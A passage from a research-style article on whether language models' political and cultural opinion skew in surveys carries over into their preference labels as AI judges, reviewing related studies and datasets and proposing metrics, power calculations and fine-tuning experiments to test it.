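Huang and colleagues turned the accepted statements into instructions for the judge, such as to choose the response that is "most respectful". About half of the ideas in the resulting public constitution were also in Anthropic's own, but the public one put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities. The researchers then trained one model with each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the prompts, the human data on helpfulness and the random seeds. This comparison is much cleaner than any between chatbots from different developers.

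Under the new principles, the public model showed less social bias than the standard model in all nine categories of BBQ and was more willing to answer questions that evidence can settle. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence, while the standard model declined to answer. But the two models showed no measurable difference in opinion skew on OpinionQA, where the public model matched every political group, from very conservative to very liberal, 2 to 3 percentage points less closely than the standard model did. The researchers believe that its scores were lower because it declined more often to give an opinion.

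The result may mean that a judge's principles have little influence on the trained model's politics, or that the labels, as with Starling, had little to do with the opinions the survey measured. The public constitution asked for impartiality but took no side on partisan issues, so there was no particular reason to expect it to move the model left or right. The training prompts were also the same attempts to draw out harmful answers, and probably few of them were about policy.

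Alternatively, the judge may have brought the same lean to its labels under both constitutions. The experiment can't test this because both models shared a judge, a base model and human data, any of which could have kept the skew constant. Huang and colleagues also had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025), a later study of how to write and evaluate constitutions, noted that researchers had not yet investigated how closely models trained this way follow specific principles. Without such a measure, it is hard to tell whether the public's principles barely changed the judge's verdicts or changed them in ways that OpinionQA doesn't detect.

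## How could one test whether survey skew and label skew go together?

No published study appears to have measured opinion skew and label skew in the same models and correlated the two. To test this directly, researchers could give a set of models an opinion survey, then have them choose between pairs of responses that people from known groups have also compared. Most of the materials for this test are already public, though some are poorly suited to it.

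### The closest studies

Elle scored the same seven reward models on OpinionQA and on PRISM, but reported the results for each dataset separately. Correlating the two sets of results would not have settled much, because a study of seven models has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if the true correlation is about 0.89 or higher.

Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, tested five models as both answerers and judges. They collected about 900 questions on which people disagree, such as whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music, each with two possible stances. When answering, a model could agree, disagree or call the question debatable. When judging, it compared two responses of up to 100 words that argued for opposite stances, and could declare a tie. The models were fairly neutral as answerers but took sides much more often as judges,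 so neutral survey answers don't guarantee neutral labels. However, this result concerns how often models take sides, whereas whether survey skew carries over to labels depends on which side they take. Each model also judged responses written by another copy of itself, so a verdict may partly reflect which side that model argues better.

The best template for comparing many models is a study of a different question, *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026). Contreras gave models from 17 developers a 300-item questionnaire about their own habits, such as adding disclaimers or refusing ambiguous requests, and each model answered it 30 times. Contreras also collected 2,500 responses to ordinary prompts and had 151 people rate a sample of 300 of them. Across the 25 models, the questionnaire scores had an average correlation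 of only 0.09 with the human ratings (95% interval −0.07 to 0.18). Llama 4 Maverick, for example, scored as slightly less guarded than average on the questionnaire, but people rated it as far more guarded than average. Verbosity was the exception, with a correlation of 0.40, but with only 25 models that could be chance.

People and AI judges agreed fairly well about the models' behavior (0.51 on average), so the ratings were not all noise, despite the low correlation. But a model's description of its habits is different from its opinion on abortion or taxes, so opinions could still predict labels better than these descriptions predicted behavior.

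### Whose preferences to compare with

Measuring label skew requires preferences from people whose groups are known, and three datasets are the obvious candidates. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records people's ratings of chatbot replies. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) released Meta's Community Alignment dataset. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) contains safety ratings of conversations with a chatbot. DICES has two parts, so its column gives two figures.

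| | PRISM | Community Alignment | DICES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Score up to four replies from 1 to 100 | Choose the best of four replies | Rate a conversation for safety |
| Raters | 1,500 | 3,603 | 123; 173 |
| Countries | Raters born in 75 countries | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India | US; US and India |
| Size | 8,011 conversations | 233,319 comparisons | 350 conversations; 990 conversations |
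| Raters per item | One | At least ten for 2,582 prompts | 123; 60–70 |

PRISM has plenty of contested material, because Kirk and colleagues asked each participant to hold two conversations about their values and two about something controversial. The sample includes 300 people from the UK and 300 from the US, matched to census figures. But everyone wrote in English, the models were told to keep replies to 50 words, and the participants were disproportionately White, Western and educated.

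A more serious problem is that participants wrote their own prompts, so only one person rated each set of replies. Groups also asked about different things. Americans, for example, asked about abortion more often than people in any other region. If a judge agrees less with one group, that may be because the group asked harder questions. Kirk and colleagues found clusters of nearly identical prompts from different people, including one in which seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked whether God exists. Comparing groups within such clusters would be fairer, but the samples would be small.

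PRISM's replies may also be too similar to reveal much about label skew. Zhang and colleagues sampled sets of four replies, each set from one model answering one everyday prompt. On average, only 15% of the sets included a reply that expressed traditional values.

For Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues therefore told a model to write each set of replies at once and to represent diverse values in it. In their tests, this raised the share of sets with a traditional reply to 60%. The dataset has a lot of data for each country. *PLURAL* (2026), which introduces a newer preference dataset, counted 53,988 rows for India and 32,648 for Brazil in Community Alignment after dropping the prompts the researchers supplied. The annotators came from a data-labeling platform, so they don't represent their countries the way a survey sample would. Two-thirds of the comparisons are not in English, which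 makes it hard to separate the effects of country and language.

The same paper describes a survey that may suit this test even better. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the same five countries. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, so about 5,000 people saw each prompt. For each one, they chose among a balanced reply, an ordinary reply from Llama, and two replies that the researchers had edited to express opposite values. Those two edited replies are close to a stance-matched pair. Professional translators produced versions of the same replies for each country.

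DICES is best for checking how much members of a group agree among themselves, because all 123 raters in its American part rated all 350 conversations. Aroyo and colleagues removed careless raters, leaving 104, of whom 23 were Black and 25 were White. But the raters judged the safety of one conversation at a time, and the people in those conversations were trying to provoke the chatbot. DICES is therefore useful for a side test of ratings but poorly suited to the main test of preference labels.

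Neither PRISM's questionnaire nor DICES records political affiliation, although the liberal lean is the best-documented opinion skew. PRISM does record religion and education, which OpinionQA also covers. To test for political skew, the safest option is probably to recruit liberals and conservatives and have them compare the same responses.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that people sometimes give an answer when they have no real attitude, and that a judge's agreement with such answers is meaningless. It recommends testing whether people's choices change with the framing of the question. A researcher could repeat some comparisons in different words and drop the prompts on which people's choices change.

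### Scoring the judge against each group

The simplest measure of label skew is the percentage of cases in which the judge agrees with each group, but this percentage is lower for divided groups even when the judge sides with their majority. Suppose one group splits 60–40 on every pair of responses and another splits 90–10. A judge that always sides with both majorities will agree with 60% of the first group and 90% of the second.

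To correct for this, let $a_G$ be the probability that the judge's choice matches that of a randomly drawn member of group $G$, and $c_G$ the probability that two different members of $G$ match each other. The judge's corrected agreement with the group is then

$$M_G=\frac{a_G-0.5}{\sqrt{0.5\,(c_G-0.5)}}$$

This is a proposal rather than an established measure. It applies the usual correction for noise to rates of agreement. A judge that guesses scores 0. In the example, $c_G$ is 0.52 for the divided group and 0.82 for the united one, and the judge scores 1 with both. Label skew towards a group is its corrected agreement minus the corrected agreement with all raters together:

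$$L_G=M_G-M_{\text{all}}$$

Suppose a judge agrees with members of G 66% of the time and with members of H 60% of the time. Members of G agree with each other 60% of the time, and members of H 54%. After correcting for disagreement within each group, the judge's agreement is 0.716 with G and 0.707 with H, so almost all of the six-point gap comes from members of H disagreeing more with each other.

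Suppose that the groups are the same size and that a member of G agrees with a member of H 55% of the time. Corrected agreement with all raters is then 0.751, and label skew is −0.035 for G and −0.043 for H. Both can be negative because the judge mostly follows preferences that the groups share. The difference between the two skews is therefore easier to interpret, and it equals $M_G-M_H$ because the figure for all raters cancels.

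One can't compute $c_G$ directly from PRISM because no two people rated the same replies. One can compute it from Community Alignment for the prompts with at least ten annotators, provided that at least two of them belong to the group. Which group agrees most can also depend on the measure of agreement. In DICES, Latine raters agreed with each other most on one measure and White raters on two others.

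The test also needs a rule for ties. Counting a tie as half an agreement works better than counting it as disagreement, which would make every judge look biased against a group with more people who habitually choose "neutral". Some annotators do seem to have this habit. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that how often a person answered "neutral" when comparing responses for helpfulness was correlated at 0.73 with how often they did so for harmlessness, though the figure is rough because only ten people did both tasks.

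A judge's choices show little about which group it favors unless the majorities of G and H prefer different responses. Suppose the majorities differ on 15% of pairs, and the share of those pairs on which a judge sides with G has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points across judges. A test with 1,000 pairs would then include about 150 useful ones. Random error in each judge's share would be about 4 points, which gives a reliability of about 0.6. With 50 useful pairs, the reliability would be only about 0.33.

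### Comparing models with each other

The cross-model test measures the correlation between opinion skew and label skew across models. A researcher would give every model the same survey with the options in different orders, since Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that correcting for order removed many of the differences between models. All the models would then judge the same pairs of responses under the same principle, with each pair shown in both orders.

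Noise shrinks the correlation. If $R_O$ is the reliability of the opinion skew scores and $R_L$ that of the label skew scores, the expected correlation is

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_O R_L}$$

With a true correlation of 0.6 and reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.6, the researcher should expect to see 0.6 × √0.42, or 0.39. The number of independent models needed to detect a correlation $r$ with 80% power, at the usual 5% significance level, is approximately

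$$n=3+\left(\frac{1.96+0.84}{\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}}\right)^2$$

For 0.39, that is about 50 models. The table shows how much the answer depends on the true correlation and on the reliabilities.

| True correlation | Models needed with reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.6 | Models needed with both reliabilities at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 205 | 105 |
| 0.6 | 50 | 25 |
| 0.8 | 27 | 13 |

Asking more questions and using more pairs is therefore worth as much as finding more models, and it is usually easier.

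To estimate reliability, a researcher can split the questions or pairs into two halves, score every model on each half, and correlate the scores. Since each half is shorter than the full test, the standard Spearman-Brown correction converts a correlation of $h$ between the halves into a reliability of $2h/(1+h)$. A correlation of 0.54 gives a reliability of 0.70, and 0.43 gives 0.60.

Repeating the same questions would give much too high a figure for reliability. In Contreras's study, models gave nearly identical questionnaire scores from one set of runs to another, with correlations of at least 0.965. But when Contreras measured the same tendencies with short scenarios instead of direct statements, the models' ranking was unrelated to their ranking on the questionnaire (average correlation −0.07).

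Opinion surveys have a similar problem. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, gave models World Values Survey questions and found that how closely their answers matched people's depended on whether the models reasoned before answering and on how the researcher picked the answer from the model's probabilities. Two common measures of this similarity were also only weakly correlated. The two halves of the survey should therefore differ in format as well as in questions. A reliability of 0.7 for opinion skew may be too high an estimate.

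The formula for the number of models also assumes that the models are independent. They are not, because developers build new models from old ones, train on overlapping text and copy each other's methods. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) estimated models' biases on many pairs of opposing opinions and found that these biases were positively correlated between most models, with systematic differences between model families.

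A common approximation shows what this costs. If $N$ models come in families of $m$, and two models from the same family correlate at $\rho_O$ in opinion skew and $\rho_L$ in label skew, the number of independent models they are worth is about

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho_O\rho_L}$$

If both correlations are 0.7, fifty models in ten families of five provide about as much information as 17 independent models. Matching 50 independent models would take about 150 models from 30 families. The 23 judges in Occhipinti and colleagues' study came from five families, so under the same assumptions they would be equivalent to about eight independent models.

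Contreras recalculated the results 17 times, leaving out one developer each time, and none of the correlations of 0.20 or more changed sign. A test of whether survey skew carries over to labels should do the same and favor many developers over many versions of one model. Including base models would also help, because the chatbots' questionnaire answers are so similar that there is little variation to correlate with label skew.

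### Comparing issues within one model

A single model's survey answers can differ widely from issue to issue. The model might give 95% to "yes" on same-sex marriage, 60% on a higher minimum wage and 20% on the death penalty. A second test could therefore check, issue by issue, whether the model's labels favor the same stances as its survey answers.

For each issue, the researcher would calculate the log-odds that the model picks "yes" in the survey and the log-odds that it prefers the response that argues for "yes". The correlation between the two across issues measures how well the model's survey answers predict its preferences between stances. Issues are much easier to find than models. *IssueBench* alone has 212, though two related issues, such as two questions about gun control, provide less evidence than two independent ones.

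Each issue needs several response pairs, because the two responses in any one pair will differ in more than stance. If a single pair has a reliability of 0.13 as a measure of the judge's preference on an issue, the average over ten pairs has a reliability of 0.60. It would be useful to check that each response sticks to its assigned side, as Radharapu and colleagues did with another copy of the model. They also found that one-word responses, such as "yes", got very low scores whatever their stance, so the responses have to be full answers.

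However, a high correlation within one model could arise even if its opinions had no influence. Nearly every model will say that vaccines are safe, and nearly every judge will prefer a response that says so, because it is true. To deal with this, a researcher can test many models on the same issues and pairs and fit

$$\ell_{mi}=\alpha_m+\gamma_i+\beta\,o_{mi}+\text{noise}$$

where $o_{mi}$ is model $m$'s survey log-odds on issue $i$ and $\ell_{mi}$ is its label log-odds. The term $\alpha_m$ covers a model's general tendency to favor "yes", and $\gamma_i$ covers whatever makes all the judges prefer one side's responses on an issue, such as better arguments or clearer writing. What remains is $\beta$, which shows whether a model that supports one side more than other models do also prefers that side's responses more than they do.

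On compulsory churchgoing, for example, if one model gives the permissive answer 90% of the time in the survey and the average model gives it 80% of the time, the difference in log-odds is about 0.8. If that model then prefers the permissive reply 60% of the time, compared with 55% for the average model, the difference in log-odds is about 0.2. This issue on its own would suggest a $\beta$ of about 0.2/0.8, or 0.25.

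Removing what the models share makes the survey log-odds less reliable. If 70% of their variation is common to all the models, 20% is specific to each model and 10% is noise, reliability falls from 0.9 to 0.67. The method also cannot detect carry-over that is the same in every model. If all the models hold the same opinion and it affects all their labels equally, $\gamma_i$ absorbs the effect. It would therefore make sense to report the simple correlation for each model alongside $\beta$.

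This test is easier to run than the cross-model test because it needs no ratings from different groups. But it measures preference for a stance, and to infer label skew from that, one must still know which responses liberals, conservatives, Indians or Americans prefer. The prompts from the YouGov survey could serve both purposes. About 42 of the 60 contrast traditional with secular values or survival with self-expression values, the same dimensions researchers have used to place models on the cultural map.

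### Other explanations for a correlation

General capability could produce a correlation across models even if survey skew does not carry over into labels. More capable models might give more liberal survey answers because of their training, and might also agree more with some groups because they judge better. In one of three set-ups, Mahajan and colleagues found that more capable models' choices matched their stated priorities more closely (Spearman correlation 0.58 across 16 models). They found no such relationship in the other two.

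A researcher can measure each judge's accuracy on pairs with a clearly correct answer and calculate the correlation that remains once accuracy is held constant:

$$r_{OL\cdot C}=\frac{r_{OL}-r_{OC}\,r_{LC}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{OC}^2)(1-r_{LC}^2)}}$$

where $O$ is opinion skew, $L$ is label skew and $C$ is capability. If the two skews correlate at 0.39 and each correlates at 0.5 with capability, only 0.19 remains.

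Position bias is easier to deal with, because averaging the log-odds from both response orders removes most of it. A researcher should also check whether a model that favors option A in the survey also favors response A when judging, since that would create a correlation unrelated to opinions.

Refusals can enter the test when a model declines a survey question, declines to choose between responses, or judges a response that is itself a refusal. People in PRISM gave refusals markedly lower scores, while a judge with a harmlessness principle may prefer them. The simplest control is to leave out pairs that contain a refusal and use only survey questions that every model answers. But those questions may be the least contested, so a second version of the analysis should count each refusal by a model as a neutral answer.

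Language matters most in comparisons between countries. Indian raters may have read replies in Hindi, and a judge with poor Hindi would agree with them less often regardless of its opinions. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that judges gave inconsistent verdicts on the same material in different languages and did worst in languages with little training data. To show how much of the skew depends on language, the judges could compare each pair in both the original language and English. Translation can change a reply's tone, though, so it would also help to measure the judges' accuracy on factual pairs in each language.

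*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, measures a judge's bias towards longer responses as how much more it prefers them than people do on the same pairs. For self-preference, it measures how much more a judge favors a related model's responses than people do, then subtracts the same figure for six unrelated judges. The same approach would work for stance. If a judge chooses the permissive reply 12 points more often than people do, and other judges choose it 9 points more often than people do, only 3 points are specific to that judge.

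Using another language model to sort responses by stance could also create a misleading result. In Contreras's study, models' descriptions of how responsive they were correlated at 0.53 with AI judges' ratings of their behavior but only 0.18 with people's ratings. Controlling for length and formatting didn't change this. The difference between the two correlations was barely significant (p = 0.04), and Contreras treats it as suggestive. People should assign the stance labels, or at least check a large sample of them, if models share a way of reading such texts that people don't.

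### Results that would count for or against carry-over

The evidence for carry-over would be strong if the cross-model correlation were clearly positive after controlling for capability, and stayed positive when any one developer's models were left out. A positive $\beta$ across issues would strengthen it further. The survey should also improve predictions of label skew. To test this, one could fit the relationship on all developers but one, predict the label skew of the remaining developer's models, and compare the errors with those from always guessing the average label skew. If the survey-based predictions are no more accurate, the survey is of little use to a developer choosing a judge, even if the correlation is statistically significant.

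A correlation near zero would count against carry-over only if both measurements were reliable and the sample was large. Barmettler's sample of eight models, for example, was too small to rule out a strong relationship between questionnaire answers and votes. If the reliabilities were 0.7 and 0.6, showing that the true correlation is below 0.3 would require an observed correlation significantly below 0.19. That takes about 100 independent models, even if the observed correlation is exactly zero. It is much easier to get 100 issues than 100 models, so the test across issues is probably the better way to look for evidence that carry-over is absent or small.

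The two tests could also give different results. Models might prefer responses that match their opinions on each issue, yet have overall survey scores too similar to distinguish one judge from another. A developer could then use the survey to find the topics on which a judge's labels need checking, but not to choose a less skewed judge. If instead all the judges had a large label skew in the same direction, and it did not vary with their overall survey scores or their answers on particular issues, the more likely causes would be things they have in common, such as a preference for hedged or polite replies. Even if both tests found a strong correlation, showing that the opinion causes the label would require an experiment that changes the opinion.

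## How could one show that the opinion itself moves the label?

A model's survey answers and its labels could be biased in the same direction without either causing the other. Training text might make a model answer "no" to compulsory churchgoing and, separately, teach it that good advice sounds relaxed. A correlational study can't distinguish this from an opinion that affects the labels. An experiment can distinguish them by changing the stance of the responses while keeping the model the same, and then changing the model's opinion while keeping the responses the same.

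### One stance-matched pair in full

The researcher starts with a survey item, "Should parents make teenagers attend religious services?", and turns it into something a user might ask, such as "My sixteen-year-old refuses to come to church any more. Should I make him go?" The researcher then writes a reply for each of the survey item's answer options.

| Reply for "yes" | Reply for "no" |
|---|---|
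| I would keep church as something the family does together. Tell him calmly that you expect him on Sundays, and ask what he dislikes about it. You could let him choose the service or sit with friends. Some teenagers who resent the rule at sixteen are glad of it later. | I would let him decide for himself whether to go. Tell him calmly that he is welcome on Sundays, and ask what he dislikes about it. You could invite him to a festival or a charity day. Some teenagers who stop going at sixteen come back of their own accord. |

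Both replies are 50 words and four sentences long. They are equally direct, and each ends with a claim that is true of some teenagers. Such close matching is unusual. For example, *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* allowed one response to be up to twice as long as the other in its tests of biases other than length.

People who would answer "yes" to the survey item and people who would answer "no", say 40 of each, then judge which reply is more useful and better written, whether or not they agree with it. They probably won't manage to ignore their own views. But if 70% of the "yes" group pick the strict reply and 68% of the "no" group pick the permissive one, the two groups favor their own side about equally, and the strict reply gets 51% of the choices overall. If the figures were 80% and 55%, the strict reply would get 62.5%, and the researcher should improve the permissive one. With 80 people,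 the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so the researcher can't show that the replies in any single pair are equally good. The errors should mostly cancel over many pairs, unless the writer is consistently better at arguing for one side.

In the survey, the judge gives "no" an average probability of 85% across both orders of the options. When it compares the replies under a principle of choosing the more helpful one, it picks the permissive reply with a probability of 80% if that reply comes first and 45% if it comes second. The log-odds are 1.39 and −0.20, and their average is 0.59, which corresponds to a probability of 64%. People chose the permissive reply 49% of the time, so a difference in quality probably doesn't explain the judge's preference.

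A common way of handling order would miss this. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) counts a win only if the same response wins in both orders, and otherwise records a tie. This judge would usually pick whichever response came first, giving a tie. Showing only one order would be worse. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the second response more than 60% of the time, while people chose it almost exactly half the time. That bias is nearly as large as the preference in the example.

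The wording of the question can also affect the label. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) found that politically contested terms and premises shift models' answers towards the side the wording suggests, so "Should I force him to go?" might favor the permissive reply. A judge may also favor the reply that fits the views of the parent, who is probably religious. To test this, the researcher could show the judge the same two replies after a question from a parent who would rather the boy stayed at home. If the judge's preference reverses, it is following the parent's apparent view and not its own survey answer.

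### How many pairs?

One item proves little, because some detail of these two replies could have decided the verdict. Suppose the judge picks the response on its own side of the survey in a share $p$ of pairs. To distinguish $p$ from 50% with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about

$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\times 0.5+0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p-0.5}\right)^2$$

independent pairs. For a preference of 60%, that is about 195. For 55%, it is about 780.

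Pairs about the same issue are not independent. If a researcher writes five pairs for each of 40 issues, and verdicts on the same issue correlate at 0.2, the 200 pairs provide only about as much information as 111 independent ones. Adding issues would help more than adding pairs per issue.

Matching the responses more closely also reduces the number of pairs needed. Suppose the judge's preference for its own side adds 0.4 in log-odds, and the researcher records only which response it chooses. If the remaining differences in quality and style have a standard deviation of 1.6, the judge will pick its own side in 60% of pairs. If careful editing reduces that standard deviation to 0.5, the judge will do so in 79% of pairs, and about 20 pairs are enough to detect the preference.

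Some of the material already exists. Fulay and colleagues published their paired political statements, and *Mitigating Bias in RAG* used some of them to make 800 questions, by giving GPT-4o both statements in a pair and having it write a short question that either could answer. Each question with its two statements is close to a prompt with two opposing responses, though people from both sides would still have to compare the statements' quality. Fulay and colleagues warn that statements written by a language model may carry its biases.

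People should also check that each response takes the intended side. This is fairly easy when the question is about a particular issue. Two members of Röttger's team placed the same 500 texts on a five-point scale from only in favor of an issue to only against it, with a separate category for refusals, and disagreed on 14. Agreement was much lower when people labeled whole documents for *Mitigating Bias in RAG*.

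### Changing the principle

The researcher can use the same pairs to test whether instructions suppress the preference. The judge sees each pair first with only the question "Which response is better?", then with a principle about helpfulness, and finally with an explicit instruction not to let the side a response takes affect the choice. If the judge picks its own side 64%, 62% and 51% of the time, respectively, a developer can largely fix the problem by adding the neutrality instruction. If it picks its own side only 40% of the time under that instruction, it has overcorrected.

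General instructions to be fair are probably not enough. Radharapu and colleagues told their judges to be as objective as possible and to ignore the order, length and source of the responses. The table shows how often three models were neutral on 100 debate topics such as immigration policy.

| Model | Neutral when answering | Tie when judging |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94% | 18% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 90% | 1% |
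| Llama 3.1 70B | 94% | 0.3% |

The instructions did not mention stance, so a more specific instruction might still work. The low number of ties also doesn't prove that the judges have political preferences, because a judge may have found one response better argued. Radharapu and colleagues noticed that when their judges rated responses one at a time, the judges focused more on reasoning and presentation than on stance. The researchers alternated the order of the stances across the data, which balances position bias overall but doesn't remove it from individual verdicts.

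### Control pairs and balanced responses

The permissive and strict replies about church differ in how much freedom they give the teenager, as well as in religion. A control pair can keep the difference in freedom without the contested topic. For example, the parent could ask whether to make the boy come along to the weekly food shopping, with one reply saying yes and the other saying no. If the judge also prefers the permissive reply 64% of the time in this pair, it favors letting teenagers decide, and survey answers about religion explain little of that preference.

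Other control pairs should involve no stance, such as two equally good ways to clean a showerhead. They show how much verdicts vary for reasons unrelated to opinion. Ye and colleagues measured part of this variation by having judges make the same judgment twice. If a judge reverses 8% of its verdicts when nothing has changed, a 9% reversal rate under a new principle is weak evidence that the principle had an effect.

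A third reply to the parent could set out the case for both sides. Suppose the judge prefers it to the strict reply 80% of the time and to the permissive reply 70% of the time. In log-odds, these preferences are 1.39 and 0.85, and the difference of 0.54 implies that the judge would choose the permissive reply over the strict one about 63% of the time, close to the 64% from the direct comparison. This agreement would be reassuring, because the indirect estimate doesn't require the judge to choose between opposing sides. It would also show that the judge's opinion rarely decides the outcome when a balanced reply is available.

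People from both sides need to confirm that the third reply is balanced. Khetan and Khetan's balanced text showed that a model's rating is not a safe substitute.

### Changing the judge's opinion

A researcher has to change the model's opinion and see whether its verdicts change with it. Stance-matched pairs can show that a response's stance affects the verdict, but not that the survey opinion is the reason.

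The researcher would train one copy of the judge on survey answers from people who attend services every week, and another on answers from people who never attend. The training should contain no responses to compare and no verdicts. The copies would then answer survey questions that were not in the training data, to confirm that their opinions had moved, and judge the same stance-matched pairs. Write $o_1$ and $o_2$ for the two copies' log-odds of answering "no" in the survey, and $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ for their log-odds of choosing the permissive reply. The effect of opinion on verdicts is then

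$$\kappa=\frac{\ell_1-\ell_2}{o_1-o_2}$$

If the two copies have survey log-odds of 3.0 and −1.0 and label log-odds of 0.75 and 0.35, $\kappa$ is 0.4/4.0, or 0.1. Both copies see the same replies, so a difference in quality between the replies affects both copies' labels in the same way and largely cancels when one label log-odds is subtracted from the other.

Comparing the copies with each other is safer than comparing one of them with the original model. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* trained copies of Google's Gemma-3 12B on different economic datasets, tested them on 400 prompts, and scored the answers from 0 (right) to 1 (left). The right-leaning dataset moved the average score 0.039 to the right, but the balanced dataset also moved it to the right, by 0.060. Someone who compared only the right-leaning copy with the original would have attributed the shift to the content of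 its training data.

Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) ran the closest published experiment, in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*. They wrote 594 statements that each express one of ten basic values, such as security or conformity, and had three open models rate them from 1 to 6. They then trained a separate copy of each model to give one value the lowest rating and leave its ratings of the other nine unchanged. They trained a control copy the same way on all its original ratings. On statements outside the training data, ratings of the chosen value fell by 2.3 to 2.6 points on average, while ratings of the other values changed by 0.2 to 0.6 points.

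Next, the copies judged posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one post, the writer has only recently got out of debt and so refuses to lend money to a struggling friend. A model that cares less about security should be more likely to blame the writer. Nie and colleagues compared the probabilities each copy gave to three verdicts (in the wrong, not in the wrong and neutral) with the control copy's. The score is the change in the probability of the expected verdict, minus the change for the opposite verdict, plus half the change for the third. If 10 percentage points move from the opposite verdict to the expected one, the score is 20.

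| Value lowered in training | Falcon3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 12.5 | 25.6 | 8.7 |
| Security | 10.6 | 12.4 | 60.7 |
| Benevolence | 3.5 | 9.0 | 14.0 |
| Conformity | −3.6 | −2.4 | −3.0 |
| Average over seven values | 5.1 | 10.6 | 18.5 |

This is the best evidence so far that changing a model's survey answers can change its judgments. The effects are modest, since an average of 18.5 corresponds to a shift of roughly 9 percentage points. Qwen's average also depends heavily on one value, security, and would be about 9.5 without it. The value assigned to each post and the expected verdict came from GPT-4o, though two people who checked 290 posts found them mostly reasonable.

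The models' survey ratings of conformity fell, but their verdicts didn't change to match, as they had for other values. Nie and colleagues noticed that most of the conformity statements were about following rules, while statements about other values described things people actively do. When GPT-4o rewrote the conformity statements in more active language, the scores became positive for all three models, between 2.0 and 3.6. Rewriting the universalism statements in less active language took Qwen's score from 14.6 to −11.8. So if a judge's labels don't move after one round of survey training, the survey's wording may be the reason, and the researcher should try other wordings before concluding that the training doesn't carry over to the labels.

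Training a copy to give many low ratings might also make it more negative in general. Nie and colleagues' control copy doesn't rule this out, because its ratings stayed the same. A stricter control would be a copy trained to rate an unrelated value lower by the same amount. The experiment also measured verdicts on a person's behavior, and nobody appears to have tested whether changing a model's ratings changes its choices between two responses.

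### Training on a country's survey answers

Experiments with national surveys have been less encouraging. *CultureLLM* (2024), an early example, trained versions of GPT-3.5 for nine languages and tested them on 59 classification tasks, such as detecting offensive language. But the prompts also described each model as knowledgeable about a particular culture, so it is hard to separate the effect of the survey answers from the effect of the prompts.

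In *From Surveys to Narratives*, Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained copies of several models, each on World Values Survey answers from one of ten linguistic and cultural regions. They then tested every copy on offensive-language data from all ten. If survey opinions carried over, the copy trained on Korean answers should do best on Korean data. For each region, they divided the score of its own copy by the best score of any copy, then averaged the results. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average was 0.76, so copies trained on other regions' answers often did better.

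Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.92, which looks much more like carry-over, but a high score can also mean that the training made no difference. If all ten copies gave identical ratings, each would equal the best and the score would be 1. The evaluation covered offensiveness and factual knowledge, not the survey, so it doesn't show how far each copy's opinions had moved.

Training on survey answers also changed how well the models followed instructions. The share of unusable answers fell from 21% to 11% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 20% to 15% for the base version. The base version also got better at detecting offensive language, and Adilazuarda and colleagues attribute such gains to better instruction-following. A test of carry-over should therefore also have each copy judge pairs with a clearly correct answer, because if one copy has become a worse judge than the other, their labels will differ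 for reasons unrelated to opinion.

A researcher could avoid retraining by adjusting the model's output scores directly. *Ideology as a Problem* (2026) does this to make a model's political classifications match those of particular annotators. To test whether a change in survey answers carries over to the verdicts, the researcher would have to fit the adjustment to survey answers alone, because fitting it to the verdicts would guarantee that they change.

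### From labels back to the survey

The researcher can also reverse the experiment by training two copies of the model on opposite preference labels, one favoring the strict reply and the other the permissive one, and then giving both the opinion survey. If survey training changes the labels and label training changes the survey answers, the two tasks probably rely on something shared. If only one kind of training affects the other task, the link is weaker, and a survey could miss a skew that a model has learned from preference data.

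*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) uses a similar set-up. It gives survey questions to four versions of one 70-billion-parameter model, saved at successive stages of training. One stage trains on preference pairs, so the versions before and after it can be compared. The paper reports that this later training and training on survey answers both erase differences between cultures. However, the models were told to answer as people with assigned characteristics, so their answers show how well they imitate people, not what they answer by default. A test of carry-over would repeat the survey without them.

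### Training students on the labels

The labels matter to a developer because they affect the trained model. A researcher could have the two copies with opposite opinions label the same response pairs, then train one student model on each set of labels. Both students would start from the same model and see the same prompts, so a consistent difference in their survey answers would have to come from the labels.

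Training results also vary at random, so one student per judge is not enough. Suppose the opinion skew of students trained on the same labels has a standard deviation of 0.01. Detecting an average difference of 0.01 between the two groups then takes about 16 students per judge, and detecting a difference of 0.02 takes four or five. For comparison, the gap between liberals and conservatives for text-davinci-003 was 0.038. The training prompts also need to include contested topics, or the labels may have little effect on the students' opinions, as seems to have happened with Starling.

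The judges' labels may be skewed even if the students don't differ. Kim and Choi (2026) found in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* that whether a judge holds a preference is a separate question from whether that preference reaches the trained model.

### What each explanation predicts

The table compares four possibilities. With full carry-over, opinions affect verdicts as strongly as they affect survey answers. With partial carry-over, the effect on verdicts is weaker or limited to some topics. The last column describes a bias that appears only in judging, such as a preference for permissive advice in a model whose survey answers are neutral.

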